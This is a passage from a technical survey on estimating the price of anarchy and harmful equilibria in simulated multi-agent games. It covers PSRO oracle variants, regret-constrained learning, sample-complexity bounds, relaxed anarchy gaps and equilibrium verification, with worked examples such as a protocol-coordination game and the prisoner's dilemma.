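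Wang and Wellman tested the opponent-minimising objective in an attack-graph game, which models the routes an intruder could take through a computer system. An attacker tries to reach certain goal nodes and a defender tries to stop it. Each player's actions reduce its own payoff, and if the attacker reaches a goal, it gains a lot and the defender loses a lot. The graph had 100 nodes, and because each side can act on any subset of them, there were about $2^{100}$ possible moves. They trained 125 varied strategies in advance and restricted the analysis to those.

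| Response objective | Defender | Attacker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −56.67 | 27.50 | −29.17 |
| Social welfare | −13.43 | 53.43 | 40.00 |
| Nash product | −29.19 | 47.68 | 18.49 |
| Minimising opponent | −84.91 | 84.98 | 0.07 |

Minimising the opponent's payoff lowered the defender's payoff by about 28 points but raised the attacker's by about 57, so the total rose. The original objective produced the most harmful equilibrium in the table when ranked by total payoff, but the opponent-minimising objective produced the most harmful one when ranked by the payoff of the worst-off agent. So here too, the analyst has to choose the measure of harm first. The analyst would also need the anarchy gap instead of the ratio, because the worst equilibrium has negative welfare.

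### The same objective in the protocol game

In the protocol game, both agents always earn the same payoff $u$, so the opponent-minimising objective becomes

$$\alpha u - (1-\alpha)u = (2\alpha - 1)\,u.$$

When $\alpha$ is above 1/2, this ranks strategies exactly as the agent's own payoff does, and a search that starts with A stays there. Below 1/2, the ranking reverses. Against A, playing A scores $5(2\alpha - 1)$, which is negative, while B and C both score zero. The oracle now leaves A, and the rest of the search depends on how it breaks the tie between B and C.

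Suppose both agents add B and the meta-solver targets the table's lowest-welfare Nash equilibrium, which plays A with probability 3/8 and B with probability 5/8. C never matches this target, so it scores highest and enters the table. If both agents had added C first, B would have entered next. Either way, the table is complete after two rounds and contains the true worst equilibrium.

But suppose the oracle breaks the tie differently for the two agents, so that agent 1 adds B and agent 2 adds C.

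| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 5 each | 0 each |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 0 each | 0 each |

B against C is an equilibrium of this table because neither agent can raise its payoff with the strategies it has. Its welfare is zero, so it becomes the new target. The oracle then finds nothing to add, because every protocol that would produce a match scores below zero, so the search stops and reports an infinite price of anarchy. In the full game, though, agent 1 could gain 1 by switching to C, and agent 2 could gain 3 by switching to B. An ordinary oracle would find both strategies, and adding them would complete the table.

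### Spiteful agents and agents caught in a bad equilibrium

A spiteful agent gives up some of its own payoff to reduce someone else's. Self-interested agents in a bad equilibrium may end up with equally low payoffs without wanting to hurt anyone. Suppose two spiteful agents start with 5 each, and each can give up 1 to reduce the other's payoff by 3. If both do so, each ends up with 1, the same as when both agents in the protocol game play C.

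| Outcome | Total payoff | Gain from switching alone | Equilibrium for self-interested agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play protocol C | 2 | −1 | Yes |
| Both sabotage | 2 | 1 | No |

Sabotage raises the opponent-minimising objective by $3(1-\alpha) - \alpha$, so agents with that objective would sabotage each other when $\alpha$ is below 3/4. Self-interested agents never would, so the price of anarchy in the sabotage game is 1. The remedy for agents who are both using C is a way to move to A together, whereas the remedy for sabotage is different preferences or a rule against it.

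An analyst can still use a spiteful oracle to generate strategies, as long as the meta-solver uses the ordinary payoffs. In the sabotage game, the oracle would add sabotage to the table, but the table's only equilibrium would still be the one without sabotage. If the meta-solver also used the spiteful objective, the search would compute an equilibrium among spiteful agents instead of one under the ordinary payoffs.

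Wang and Wellman deliberately made this kind of double change to compute Berge equilibria. In a two-player Berge equilibrium, neither player can raise the *other's* payoff by changing its own strategy. They showed that these are the Nash equilibria of the game with the two players' payoffs swapped. If the meta-solver finds Berge equilibria and an exact oracle maximises the other player's payoff, PSRO stops at a Berge equilibrium of the full game.

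Good intentions don't guarantee a good result there either. In one of their examples, each player picks $-1$ or $1$ and earns the other's number minus 5 times its own. Self-interested players both pick $-1$ and earn 8 in total, while players who maximise each other's payoff both pick 1 and earn $-8$ in total. The second outcome isn't a Nash equilibrium, so it doesn't count towards the price of anarchy.

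Whatever objective produced a candidate, the analyst therefore has to retest it with an oracle that maximises each agent's own payoff:

1. Compute the lowest-welfare equilibrium of the table from the ordinary payoffs.
2. Train an ordinary best response to it for each agent.
3. If any agent gains, add that agent's new strategy to the table and return to step 1.
4. If nobody gains, record the candidate, then use the modified oracle to look for further strategies.

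If the payoffs and the oracle are exact, every candidate recorded in step 4 is an equilibrium of the full game, no matter how its strategies were added to the table. With a simulator, the retest is also subject to statistical error.

Searches for good outcomes need the same test. In the small Traveler's Dilemma, suppose the social-welfare objective uses $\alpha = 0.7$ and both travellers start by claiming 5. Claiming 5 scores 6, while undercutting to 4 scores $0.7 \times 7 + 0.3 \times 3 = 5.8$. The search therefore stops at a profile that isn't an equilibrium.

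### Imitating bad behaviour

A spiteful oracle moves away from A but not toward any particular behaviour. Ex²PSRO, a method from Nguyen and colleagues, gives the oracle behaviour to imitate. In each round, it builds an exploration policy that copies behaviour with high welfare, meaning the summed benefit to all players. It then trains a response to the current target while keeping that response similar to the exploration policy. In a bargaining game and a social dilemma, Ex²PSRO tended to find equilibria with higher welfare than ordinary PSRO did, with no extra simulation.

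A standard way to write such a response is

$$\max_{\pi}\; u_i(\pi, \sigma_{-i}) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, e),$$

where $e$ is the exploration policy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much $\pi$ differs from it. The larger $\lambda$ is, the more closely the new strategy imitates $e$. In a one-shot game, the solution plays each option $k$ with probability proportional to $e(k)\exp(u_k/\lambda)$, where $u_k$ is what $k$ earns against the target.

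An analyst looking for harm could build $e$ from behaviour with low welfare, but copying the worst outcomes would not work in the protocol game. If the data come from agents who choose at random, the worst outcomes are the mismatches, in which A, B and C appear equally often, so imitating them gives a uniform $e$ with no preference for C. The analyst would have to keep only outcomes in which neither agent could have gained by switching. Among those, the match on C has the lowest welfare.

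Suppose the filtered data give an exploration policy that plays C 90% of the time and A and B 5% each. If the target is A, the result depends on $\lambda$:

- **With $\lambda = 2$,** the new strategy plays C 58% of the time and A 39%. A earns more against this strategy than the strategy earns against itself, so both agents playing A is still the table's only equilibrium.
- **With $\lambda = 5$,** it plays C 83% of the time and A 13%. The table then has new equilibria with low welfare, and C is the best response to the worst of them, so an ordinary oracle adds it.

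Imitation therefore only has to bring the search close enough to C for ordinary best responses to reach it. But the data must include some agents matching on C, and a search that has only played A produces no such examples.

The pull towards $e$ must also fade, or $e$ must move with the agents. Otherwise, the result may not be an equilibrium. *Convex Markov Games* (2024) uses temporary imitation in the prisoner's dilemma, where each agent gains by defecting but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Starting from human play, the algorithm found a strategy profile that was only slightly different, gave each agent a higher payoff, and was about a thousand times less exploitable.

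In *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, Leal (2026) measured the downside of a fixed pull toward a reference policy. Agents learned by playing each other while a penalty kept them close to that policy. They played small two-player zero-sum games with many equilibria, including Kuhn poker, a three-card game. Its equilibria differ in how often the first player bluffs with a jack, from never to a third of the time.

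The reference determined where the agents ended up. When Leal started them at the equilibrium with a bluffing rate of 0.05 but set the reference to the one with a rate of 0.30, they finished at 0.30. With the two rates swapped, they finished at 0.05. But when the reference was not an equilibrium and never changed, the total the players could gain by deviating stayed between 0.08 and 0.25. These errors are large, since the game is worth only about 0.056 to the player with the advantage.

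Periodically moving the reference to the agents' current policy nearly eliminated the error but gave up some control over how the agents played. With a reference that favoured cautious play, the possible gain fell to 0.0005, but the agents bluffed at a rate of 0.115 instead of the theoretical 0.029.

In some games, steering was also least accurate at the edges of the equilibrium set. In one, Leal requested an equilibrium at 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1/3, but the agents reached one at about 0.19. This is a problem for searches for harmful equilibria, because if welfare varies linearly across the set, the worst equilibrium lies on the edge. Leal's games can't show how much harm steering would find, since every equilibrium of a zero-sum game has the same total payoff.

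### Training all the agents together under a regret limit

Instead of training one agent at a time against a fixed target, a search can train everyone together, with welfare as the objective and regret as a constraint. Lee, Lelli and colleagues (2026), in *Phi-Actor-Critic*, do this to find outcomes with high welfare. Leaving aside a condition that keeps the agents exploring, their problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i Q_i\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad M_i(\pi) \le \delta \ \text{ for every agent } i.$$

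Here $Q_i$ is the long-run payoff that agent $i$ can expect from the current joint action, $M_i$ measures the agent's regret, and $\delta$ is the limit on that regret. Each agent has a penalty weight that rises when its regret is above the limit and falls when its regret is below it. Computing regret exactly would require simulating every alternative action, so a neural network called a critic learns to predict the gain from each one.

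Lee and colleagues compared the method with several standard learning algorithms. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two of these ended up at mutual defection, while the new method reached mutual cooperation. Cooperation isn't an equilibrium in a single round, because each agent would gain by defecting. In the repeated game, its stability depends on whether the agents punish defection in later rounds, which an independent retest could check. In Harvest, a game in which apples regrow faster if the agents leave more on the trees, the method earned a collective reward of 134, compared with 117 and 94 for two alternatives.

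In another of their experiments, which is more relevant to finding harm, agents had to spread out over a set of landmarks without colliding. Of the five algorithms tested, COMA had the lowest reward, −91, and the lowest measured regret, 44. The new method had a reward of −42 and a regret of 460. An analyst looking for bad equilibria would want to retest the COMA result first, because the agents performed poorly and apparently had little reason to change their strategies.

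Lee and colleagues test only maximising welfare. Reversing the sign of the welfare term would let the same method search directly for harmful outcomes with low regret. This search would resemble the mediator's problem of Zhang and colleagues, but with a learned estimate of regret. It would face two difficulties.

Firstly, their regret measure penalises bad luck. For each joint action the agents play, the critic predicts how much agent $i$ would have gained from each alternative, and negative values become zero. Only then does the method average over joint actions. At a mixed equilibrium, an agent often finds afterwards that another action would have paid more, even though it could not have known this in advance. At the fully mixed equilibrium of the protocol game, where every protocol $k$ has $v_k p_k = 15/23$, an exact critic would give

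$$M_i = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)\,v_k = \frac{15}{23}\sum_k (1-p_k) = \frac{30}{23} \approx 1.30,$$

although the true regret is zero. With a small limit, the reversed method would exclude the worst equilibrium and settle at or near C. To avoid this, the analyst would have to average the gains over the other agents' actions before setting negative values to zero.

Second, a search that minimises welfare will favour profiles whose regret the critic underestimates. Even with a perfect critic, a nonzero regret limit admits profiles that are not exact equilibria. If the limit is $\delta$ and applies to the true expected gain from always playing one protocol, each agent in the protocol game can earn as little as $15/23 - \delta$ when a mediator coordinates them. A limit of 0.1 can raise the apparent price of anarchy from about 7.7 to 9.1. The retest should therefore use a newly trained oracle instead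 of the critic that guided the search, and the analyst should repeat the search with smaller limits to see whether the result changes.

A search can also leave the agents unchanged and steer them from outside. Groups of language-model agents often settle on low-welfare equilibria when left alone. In *Learning to Mediate Equilibrium Selection in LLM Games*, Liu, Riemer and colleagues train a controller for such groups, using only welfare feedback and no access to the agents' internals. Reversing the sign of that feedback would train the controller to steer the agents toward low-welfare outcomes. But an outcome that lasts only while the controller intervenes is not an equilibrium of the original game, so the analyst would have to remove the controller and retest whether the outcome persists.

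## Can the price of anarchy be estimated from simulations?

Every entry in a simulated payoff table is an average over a limited number of noisy runs. More runs make the entries more accurate, but they don't necessarily give an accurate price of anarchy. Cousins and colleagues proved that no number of runs fixed in advance can guarantee a good estimate of the worst equilibrium's welfare, which the price of anarchy depends on. Simulation can provide bounds on the price of anarchy, though these are often loose, and an accurate estimate of a relaxed version of the anarchy gap.

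### How many runs a payoff table needs

The analysis starts from a table $\hat u$ whose entries are all close to the true payoffs. If

$$|\hat u_i(s) - u_i(s)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every pure profile } s,$$

then $\hat u$ is a uniform approximation of the game. Here $\varepsilon$ is an error in payoffs, and $r$ will stand for a regret tolerance.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, gives a sufficient number of runs. Cousins, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games*, state it as

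$$m = \frac{c^2 \ln(2N/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs of each profile. The payoff from a single run lies in an interval of width $c$, there are $N$ payoffs to estimate, and $\delta$ is the acceptable probability that any of the estimates is off by more than $\varepsilon$.

The protocol game has nine profiles and two agents, so $N = 18$. Suppose an analyst knows only that payoffs lie between 0 and 5, and wants every entry to be within 0.1 of the truth with 95% confidence. Then

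$$m = \frac{25\,\ln(36/0.05)}{2 \times 0.01} \approx 8{,}224$$

runs per profile, or about 74,000 in total. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. Doubling the number of payoffs adds only 866 runs per profile, because $N$ appears inside a logarithm, but the analyst then has twice as many profiles to simulate.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the noisiest possible case, in which each run returns either 0 or 5 with equal probability. Bennett's inequality takes the variance into account, so about 530 runs per profile are enough if the standard deviation of a single run is at most 0.5. The analyst rarely knows the variance beforehand, but *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald, 2022) uses a version of the inequality that estimates it from the same runs.

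The analyst can also stop sampling some entries early. The 2022 method of Cousins and colleagues drops an entry once its estimate is accurate enough. Mishra and colleagues also drop entries that are clearly not close to a best response, which in some cases saved up to half of the simulator runs. The second rule suits a search for equilibria but is risky when estimating the price of anarchy, because self-interested agents may never choose the outcome that is best for the group. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is never a best response, so sampling would stop early on the payoffs that determine the best achievable welfare.

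### From accurate payoffs to approximate equilibria

An agent's regret is the difference between two payoffs. If each is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the regret is off by at most $2\varepsilon$. The same is true of mixed strategies, because their payoffs are averages of the table's entries. Let $E_r(u)$ be the set of profiles whose regret is at most $r$ under payoffs $u$. Then

$$E_0(u) \;\subseteq\; E_{2\varepsilon}(\hat u) \;\subseteq\; E_{4\varepsilon}(u).$$

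Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019) proved this containment result in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*. With an error of 0.1 in the protocol game, every true equilibrium has a regret of at most 0.2 in the estimated table, so an analyst who lists all profiles with an estimated regret of at most 0.2 will include every true equilibrium. Every profile on the list has a true regret of at most 0.4. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues note that estimating the price of anarchy requires more than one equilibrium, and this result covers all of them.

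Pruning can invalidate the second half of the result. Mishra and colleagues give a counterexample in which, under an earlier pruning rule, a profile has small regret in the table but large regret in the real game, and they propose rules that prevent this.

### Why no number of runs is always enough

Containment limits regret, not welfare. A profile can have almost no regret and still be far from every equilibrium in welfare. Cousins and colleagues construct a two-agent game where this happens, with a large number $c$ and a tiny number $\gamma$ (the row agent's payoff comes first):

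| | Column agent plays A | Column agent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row agent plays A** | $\gamma,\ -\gamma$ | $-\gamma,\ \gamma$ |
| **Row agent plays B** | $\gamma - c,\ -\gamma$ | $c - \gamma,\ \gamma$ |

The column agent's payoff depends only on its own choice. If $\gamma$ is negative, the column agent plays A, the row agent's best response is A, and the total payoff is 0. If $\gamma$ is positive, the column agent plays B, the row agent's best response is B, and the total payoff is $c$. Either way there is only one equilibrium, so it is both the best and the worst.

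When $c = 10$, changing $\gamma$ from −0.01 to 0.01 changes each payoff by at most 0.02 and leaves the best achievable welfare at 10. But the price of anarchy is infinite for one value of $\gamma$ and 1 for the other. If payoffs range over an interval of width 20, determining the sign of $\gamma$ with 95% confidence using Hoeffding's inequality requires about 11.5 million runs per profile. Halving $\gamma$ quadruples this number. Any number of runs chosen in advance is too small for some value of $\gamma$, and $c$ can be arbitrarily large.

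Most games are not this finely balanced. In the protocol game, an agent that leaves a match loses at least 1, and at every mismatch some agent could gain at least 3 by switching, so payoff errors of 0.1 can't create or destroy a pure equilibrium. If the estimated table happens to be exactly right, an analyst who knows only that each payoff is within 0.1 of its true value can conclude that the best welfare is between 9.8 and 10.2 and the worst pure equilibrium's welfare is between 1.8 and 2.2. The price of anarchy over pure equilibria is then between about 4.5 and 5.7. The impossibility result rules out a guarantee for every game, but an analyst can still check whether the gains and losses in a particular table are large compared with its error.

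### The bounds that survive

Without such a check, the analyst still has bounds. Let $\lambda$ be the most that welfare can change when every payoff changes by at most 1. It is 1 for the average payoff and $n$ for the sum of $n$ agents' payoffs. Write $\hat W$ for welfare computed from the estimated table. Since every true equilibrium is in $E_{2\varepsilon}(\hat u)$,

$$\text{price of anarchy} \;\le\; \frac{\max_s \hat W(s) + \lambda\varepsilon}{\min_{\sigma \in E_{2\varepsilon}(\hat u)} \hat W(\sigma) - \lambda\varepsilon},$$

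as long as the denominator is positive. The lower bound is much weaker. Some profile in $E_{2\varepsilon}(\hat u)$ is a real equilibrium, but the analyst doesn't know which, and has to allow for it being the best of them:

$$\text{price of anarchy} \;\ge\; \frac{\max_s \hat W(s) - \lambda\varepsilon}{\max_{\sigma \in E_{2\varepsilon}(\hat u)} \hat W(\sigma) + \lambda\varepsilon}.$$

This is really a bound on the price of stability, which is never larger than the price of anarchy.

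For the protocol game with mixed strategies and an error of 0.1, the lowest total payoff among profiles with regret up to 0.2 is about 1.23. The upper bound is therefore 10.2 divided by 1.03, or about 9.9, while the true value is 7.7. The lower bound is 9.8 divided by 10.2, which is uninformative because the price of anarchy is never below 1. In the two-by-two game, the bounds on the worst equilibrium's welfare run from about 0 to about $c$, so the price of anarchy could be any value from 1 up.

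Cousins and colleagues can tighten the lower bound if welfare at approximate equilibria stays close to welfare at exact ones, meaning that for some constant $K$, every profile with regret $r$ has welfare within $Kr$ of some exact equilibrium's. They admit that this condition is difficult to justify. In the two-by-two game with $\gamma = 0.01$, the profile where both agents play A has regret 0.02 and welfare 10 below the equilibrium's, so $K$ would have to be at least 500.

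### How quickly welfare moves with the tolerance

How loose these bounds are depends on how much welfare changes when a little regret is allowed. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) study this in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, using a curve they call the exploitability-welfare frontier. For each tolerance $r$, it gives the highest total payoff of any coarse correlated equilibrium in which no agent could gain more than $r$ by deviating. They prove that the curve never falls, is concave and consists of straight segments. Its slope has no upper limit that holds for all games, so no single value of $K$ would work for every game.

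Their prisoner's dilemma gives each agent 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. With no tolerance, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, where the total payoff is 0.4. If a mediator instead flips a coin to choose which agent cooperates and which defects, the total is 1, and an agent that always defected would gain only 0.1 on average. The first 0.1 of tolerance therefore raises the total by 0.6. To raise it further, the mediator has to move towards mutual cooperation, where each agent could gain 0.4 by defecting. Reaching the maximum total of 1.2 adds only 0.2 and takes another 0.3 of tolerance.

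An analyst looking for harm needs the opposite curve, which gives the *lowest* welfare at each tolerance. Reversing the objective of the same linear programme gives this curve, so it is convex, never rises and also consists of straight segments. In the protocol game, the lowest welfare falls by twice the tolerance until the tolerance reaches 8/23, then falls more slowly and reaches zero at 15/16.

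| Regret tolerance | Prisoner's dilemma: highest total | Apparent price of stability | Protocol game: lowest total | Apparent price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 3.0 | 1.30 | 7.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.2 | 1.10 | 9.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.07 | 1.1 | 0.90 | 11.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.13 | 1.1 | 0.70 | 14.2 |

A looser tolerance can lower the measured price of stability and raise the measured price of anarchy, so a reported price of anarchy means little without its tolerance. The size of the effect varies a lot between games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the price of anarchy is 3 at every tolerance because mutual defection already has the lowest total payoff of any outcome.

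### When several agents can deviate together

Liu and colleagues focus mainly on deviations by groups. An equilibrium only has to withstand one agent changing its strategy at a time. Two agents using protocol C would each lose 1 by switching alone, but each would gain 4 if they switched to A together. If pairs could deviate, both playing A would be the only stable outcome, and the price of anarchy would be 1.

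In many games, every outcome leaves some group of agents able to gain by deviating together. In the prisoner's dilemma, two defectors would rather both cooperate, and at any other outcome at least one agent would rather defect. Liu and colleagues therefore look for the joint distribution that minimizes the largest average gain any group can get by deviating. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is a coin flip between the two outcomes in which only one agent defects, where neither a single agent nor the pair can gain more than 0.1 per agent.

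In their experiments, standard learning algorithms settled on mutual defection, where both players could gain 0.4 by deviating together. In a version of the Stag Hunt, the same algorithms reached the worse of two equilibria, while the new method reached the better one. In random games in which agents interact in pairs, the amount agents could gain by deviating jointly from the algorithms' outcomes grew with the size of the game. Whether joint deviations should count depends on the system. Firms can sign an agreement to change standards together, but drivers on a road network usually can't coordinate their routes.

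When the group includes every agent, the most it can gain in total is the best achievable welfare minus the current welfare. At the worst equilibrium, this difference is the anarchy gap. In the protocol game, the gap over the pure equilibria is 8, because the two agents would gain 4 each if both switched from C to A.

### Relaxing the gap so that it can be estimated

When the welfare of the worst equilibrium is near zero, a small error in measuring it changes the ratio much more than the anarchy gap. For example, if the optimum is 10, mistaking a welfare of 0.2 for 0.1 raises the ratio from 50 to 100, but the gap only from 9.8 to 9.9.

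But the gap still depends on which profiles are exact equilibria, so it fails in the two-by-two game too. Cousins and colleagues therefore replace the equilibrium requirement with a penalty. They add $\Lambda$ times the regret to the welfare of every profile and take the lowest result:

$$\text{relaxed gap} = \max_s W(s) \;-\; \min_s \big[\,W(s) + \Lambda\, r(s)\,\big].$$

With $\Lambda = 0$, regret doesn't matter and the second term is the worst welfare of any profile at all. As $\Lambda$ grows, profiles with regret become too expensive and only equilibria are left. This is the same idea as the price on disobedience in Zhang and colleagues' mediator game. For the pure profiles of the protocol game, the numbers are:

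| Profile | Welfare | Regret | Welfare plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Both B | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Both C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| One A, one B | 0 | 5 | $5\Lambda$ |
| One A, one C | 0 | 5 | $5\Lambda$ |
| One B, one C | 0 | 3 | $3\Lambda$ |

The relaxed gap is $10 - \min(2, 3\Lambda)$. It is 10 at $\Lambda = 0$, falls to 9 at $\Lambda = 1/3$, and reaches the true value of 8 at $\Lambda = 2/3$, where it remains for all larger $\Lambda$.

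The error bound follows from adding up what a payoff error can do. It changes the best welfare by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$. It changes the welfare of a profile by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ and the regret by at most $2\varepsilon$, so the penalised minimum moves by at most $(\lambda + 2\Lambda)\varepsilon$. Together,

$$|\text{estimated relaxed gap} - \text{true relaxed gap}| \;\le\; 2(\lambda + \Lambda)\,\varepsilon.$$

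In the protocol game, $\lambda = 2$ because welfare is the sum of two payoffs. Running each profile 8,224 times gives an error of 0.1, and with $\Lambda = 2/3$ the estimate is then within about 0.53 of the true value. An analyst doesn't know beforehand that 2/3 is large enough, and might choose $\Lambda = 10$ to be safe. The same accuracy would then take about 167,000 runs per profile.

The bound holds for every game, including the one whose exact gap changes abruptly with $\gamma$. With $c = 10$ and $\Lambda = 2$, moving $\gamma$ from $-0.01$ to $0.01$ drops the exact gap from 10 to 0, but the relaxed gap falls only from 10 to 9.96. The estimate is stable because the relaxation counts a profile with a regret of 0.02 as almost an equilibrium. Cousins and colleagues see this as a strength, since real agents tend to play near an equilibrium, not exactly at one. But for anyone who cares about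 exact equilibria, 9.96 is misleading, because the game's only equilibrium at $\gamma = 0.01$ is also its best outcome.

The method needs adjusting when a game has no pure equilibrium and the analyst considers only pure profiles, because the relaxed gap then falls without limit as $\Lambda$ grows. Cousins and colleagues handle this by penalising only the regret above the smallest regret of any profile, which doubles the error bound. The method also requires a welfare measure that responds smoothly to payoffs. The average payoff and the lowest payoff both do, but Nash welfare does not. If two agents earn 0 and 4, raising the first payoff to 0.01 raises their Nash welfare from 0 to 0.2.

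### The test on noisy copies

Cousins and colleagues tested the relaxed gap on a randomly generated congestion game with three players, three shared facilities and payoffs between −2 and 2. They made 600 noisy copies of the game by adding an error of up to ±0.2 to every payoff, and computed the relaxed gap of each copy for ten values of $\Lambda$ from 0 to 25. They did this under two noise models, one in which most errors were close to zero, as they would be after averaging many runs, and one in which most were close to ±0.2.

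The estimates were biased, but they were less biased and varied less when the errors clustered near zero. They were very noisy at $\Lambda = 25$. With average payoff as the welfare measure, the theoretical bound is 0.4 at $\Lambda = 0$, 0.8 at $\Lambda = 1$ and 10.4 at $\Lambda = 25$. The bound at $\Lambda = 25$ is useless because average payoffs in this game can differ by at most 4.

Some bias is unavoidable. At $\Lambda = 0$, the relaxed gap is the highest welfare minus the lowest. Taking the extremes of many noisy values tends to overestimate the highest and underestimate the lowest, so the gap tends to be too large. The experiment covers one small game with artificial noise, so it illustrates the bound but doesn't show how large $\Lambda$ should be in practice.

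### What behaviour cannot reveal about welfare

Adding a constant to every payoff leaves the gap unchanged, but some other changes that don't affect agents' incentives do change it. Suppose each agent in the protocol game gets a bonus of 2 whenever the other agent plays C. Neither agent can influence its own bonus, so the incentives and the equilibria stay the same. But the total payoff when both agents play C rises from 2 to 6. Over pure equilibria, the gap falls from 8 to 4 and the price of anarchy from 5 to 5/3.

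Piliouras and colleagues call such games strategically equivalent. Standard learning dynamics follow identical paths in both, so an observer can't tell from the agents' behaviour which game they are playing. An analyst who infers payoffs from behaviour can therefore predict the equilibria correctly and still get both the gap and the ratio wrong. A simulator that reports payoffs directly avoids this problem, provided its payoffs include the effects agents have on each other.

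### Which way an incomplete search errs

Besides noise in the payoffs, there may be error because the search missed equilibria or good outcomes. If the payoffs are exact, the equilibria are confirmed and welfare is positive, these omissions can make the estimated price of anarchy too low but never too high. With exact payoffs and confirmed equilibria, the same is true of the difference between the best welfare and the worst equilibrium's welfare, even if welfare isn't positive.

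The price of stability has no such guarantee, because missing the best outcome lowers the estimate while missing the best equilibrium raises it. In the protocol game, an analyst who knows that the optimum is 10 but has found only the equilibria on B and C would report 10/6, or about 1.7, when the true value is 1. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the estimate is 1 if the search never finds cooperation, when the true value is 3.

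With exact payoffs, the relaxed gap is an upper bound on the true gap, whereas a search gives a lower bound. The penalty is zero at an exact equilibrium, so the penalised minimum is never above the worst equilibrium's welfare. If a search finds only the equilibria on A and B, the gap is at least 4. If the relaxed gap over all pure profiles is 9, the true gap over pure equilibria lies between 4 and 9. The upper bound is guaranteed only if the analyst has simulated every strategy.

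Noise can reverse the direction of a search's error, because the lowest of several estimates is likely to be one that came out too low. Suppose two equilibria both have a welfare of 2, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1.8 or 2.2. The lower of the two estimates is 1.8 three times out of four, and 1.9 on average. Simulating the chosen equilibrium again with new runs removes this bias. The analyst can also divide a low estimate of the optimum by a high estimate of the equilibrium's welfare. When both agents play C and the error is 0.1, this gives 9.8/2.2, so the price of anarchy is at least about 4.45.

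### Confirming an equilibrium with new deviators

All of these lower bounds assume that the candidate is a real equilibrium. To test this assumption, the analyst freezes every agent's strategy except one, trains a new strategy for that agent from scratch, and measures its gain in new runs. The analyst repeats this for each agent and takes the largest gain as the estimated regret. The new strategy is trained from scratch because the oracle that guided the search may repeatedly fail to find the same deviation. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) does this in games too large for an exact calculation, training new best responses against saved versions of the strategies.

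Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measured how much of the possible gain a trained deviator misses. Their deviator combined reinforcement learning with a search over possible continuations, and could consult the frozen opponent's strategy while searching. In two small games, Liar's Dice and Leduc poker, it recovered between 86% and 99.6% of the exact possible gain, summed over the two players. They then tested it in a much larger poker game, with about $4 \times 10^{13}$ distinguishable situations, against three simple strategies whose weaknesses they could calculate exactly. They compared the results with an existing method that relies on a hand-written poker rule.

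| Frozen strategy | Exact possible gain (big blinds per game) | Share found by the trained deviator | Share found by the poker rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always call | 2.33 | 69% | 99.1% |
| Act at random | 8.80 | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Each method missed about a third of the possible gain against one opponent and almost none of it against the others. Running several different deviators and keeping the largest gain is therefore safer than running one for longer.

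Even if the deviator finds no gain, the regret may not be zero. The poker results don't show how likely such a miss is, because the frozen strategies were all very weak. Near an equilibrium the remaining gains are small, and a learning program can easily miss them because of noise. One way to calibrate the test is to replace one agent's strategy with a slightly worse one and check that the deviator recovers the known loss.

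Some methods can put an upper limit on regret. *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* (2024) does this without training anything. It divides what a bidder might observe into small regions, considers only one fixed bid per region, and restricts the bids to a grid. It can then estimate the best possible deviation from a finite set of simulated auctions, adding an allowance for the grid and for sampling error. The number of bids to check grows quickly with the number of items a bid covers. With 20 price levels per item, there are 20 possible bids for one item and 64 million for six.

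### Certifying one equilibrium is cheaper than ruling out a worse one

Inside a payoff table, an upper limit on regret doesn't require every entry. A profile's regret depends only on what happens when one agent deviates from it. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, count the entries needed. If two agents have $n_1$ and $n_2$ strategies and the equilibrium uses $k_1$ and $k_2$ of them, the number is

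$$n_1 k_2 + n_2 k_1 - k_1 k_2.$$

When two agents have 21 strategies each, checking an equilibrium that mixes two strategies per agent requires 80 of the 441 payoff entries, and checking one that mixes twelve per agent requires 360. If the analyst can't simulate all of these, Lanier and colleagues fill the missing ones with the highest possible payoff. No deviation then looks worse than it is, so the calculated regret, plus an allowance for sampling error, is still a valid upper limit on the true regret. The entries where both agents play equilibrium strategies must still be simulated.

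They also show that an error in an entry affects an agent's regret only in proportion to how often the opponent plays the strategy involved. The usual bound, twice the largest error in the table, doesn't account for this. In 240 test runs, it typically overstated the true regret by a factor of 11.4, compared with 2.3 for their tightest bound. The tightest bound requires the true payoffs, so it can only be used to study the method, but the limit based on filled-in entries can be calculated in practice.

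Guaranteeing the accuracy of every payoff in the table takes far more simulation. Lanier and colleagues compared their approach with methods that estimate every payoff to a set accuracy and drop entries along the way. On tables with 21 strategies per agent, those methods could not drop any entries until they had used about 100 times as much simulation as one ordinary pass through the table.

A lower bound on the price of anarchy takes much less evidence than an upper bound. With exact payoffs, an analyst can prove from five of the nine entries in the protocol game that both agents playing C is an equilibrium, and with a sixth, both playing A, that the price of anarchy is at least 5. To prove that no pure equilibrium is worse, the analyst also needs the other three entries.

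## What has been measured in traffic, auctions and economic simulations?

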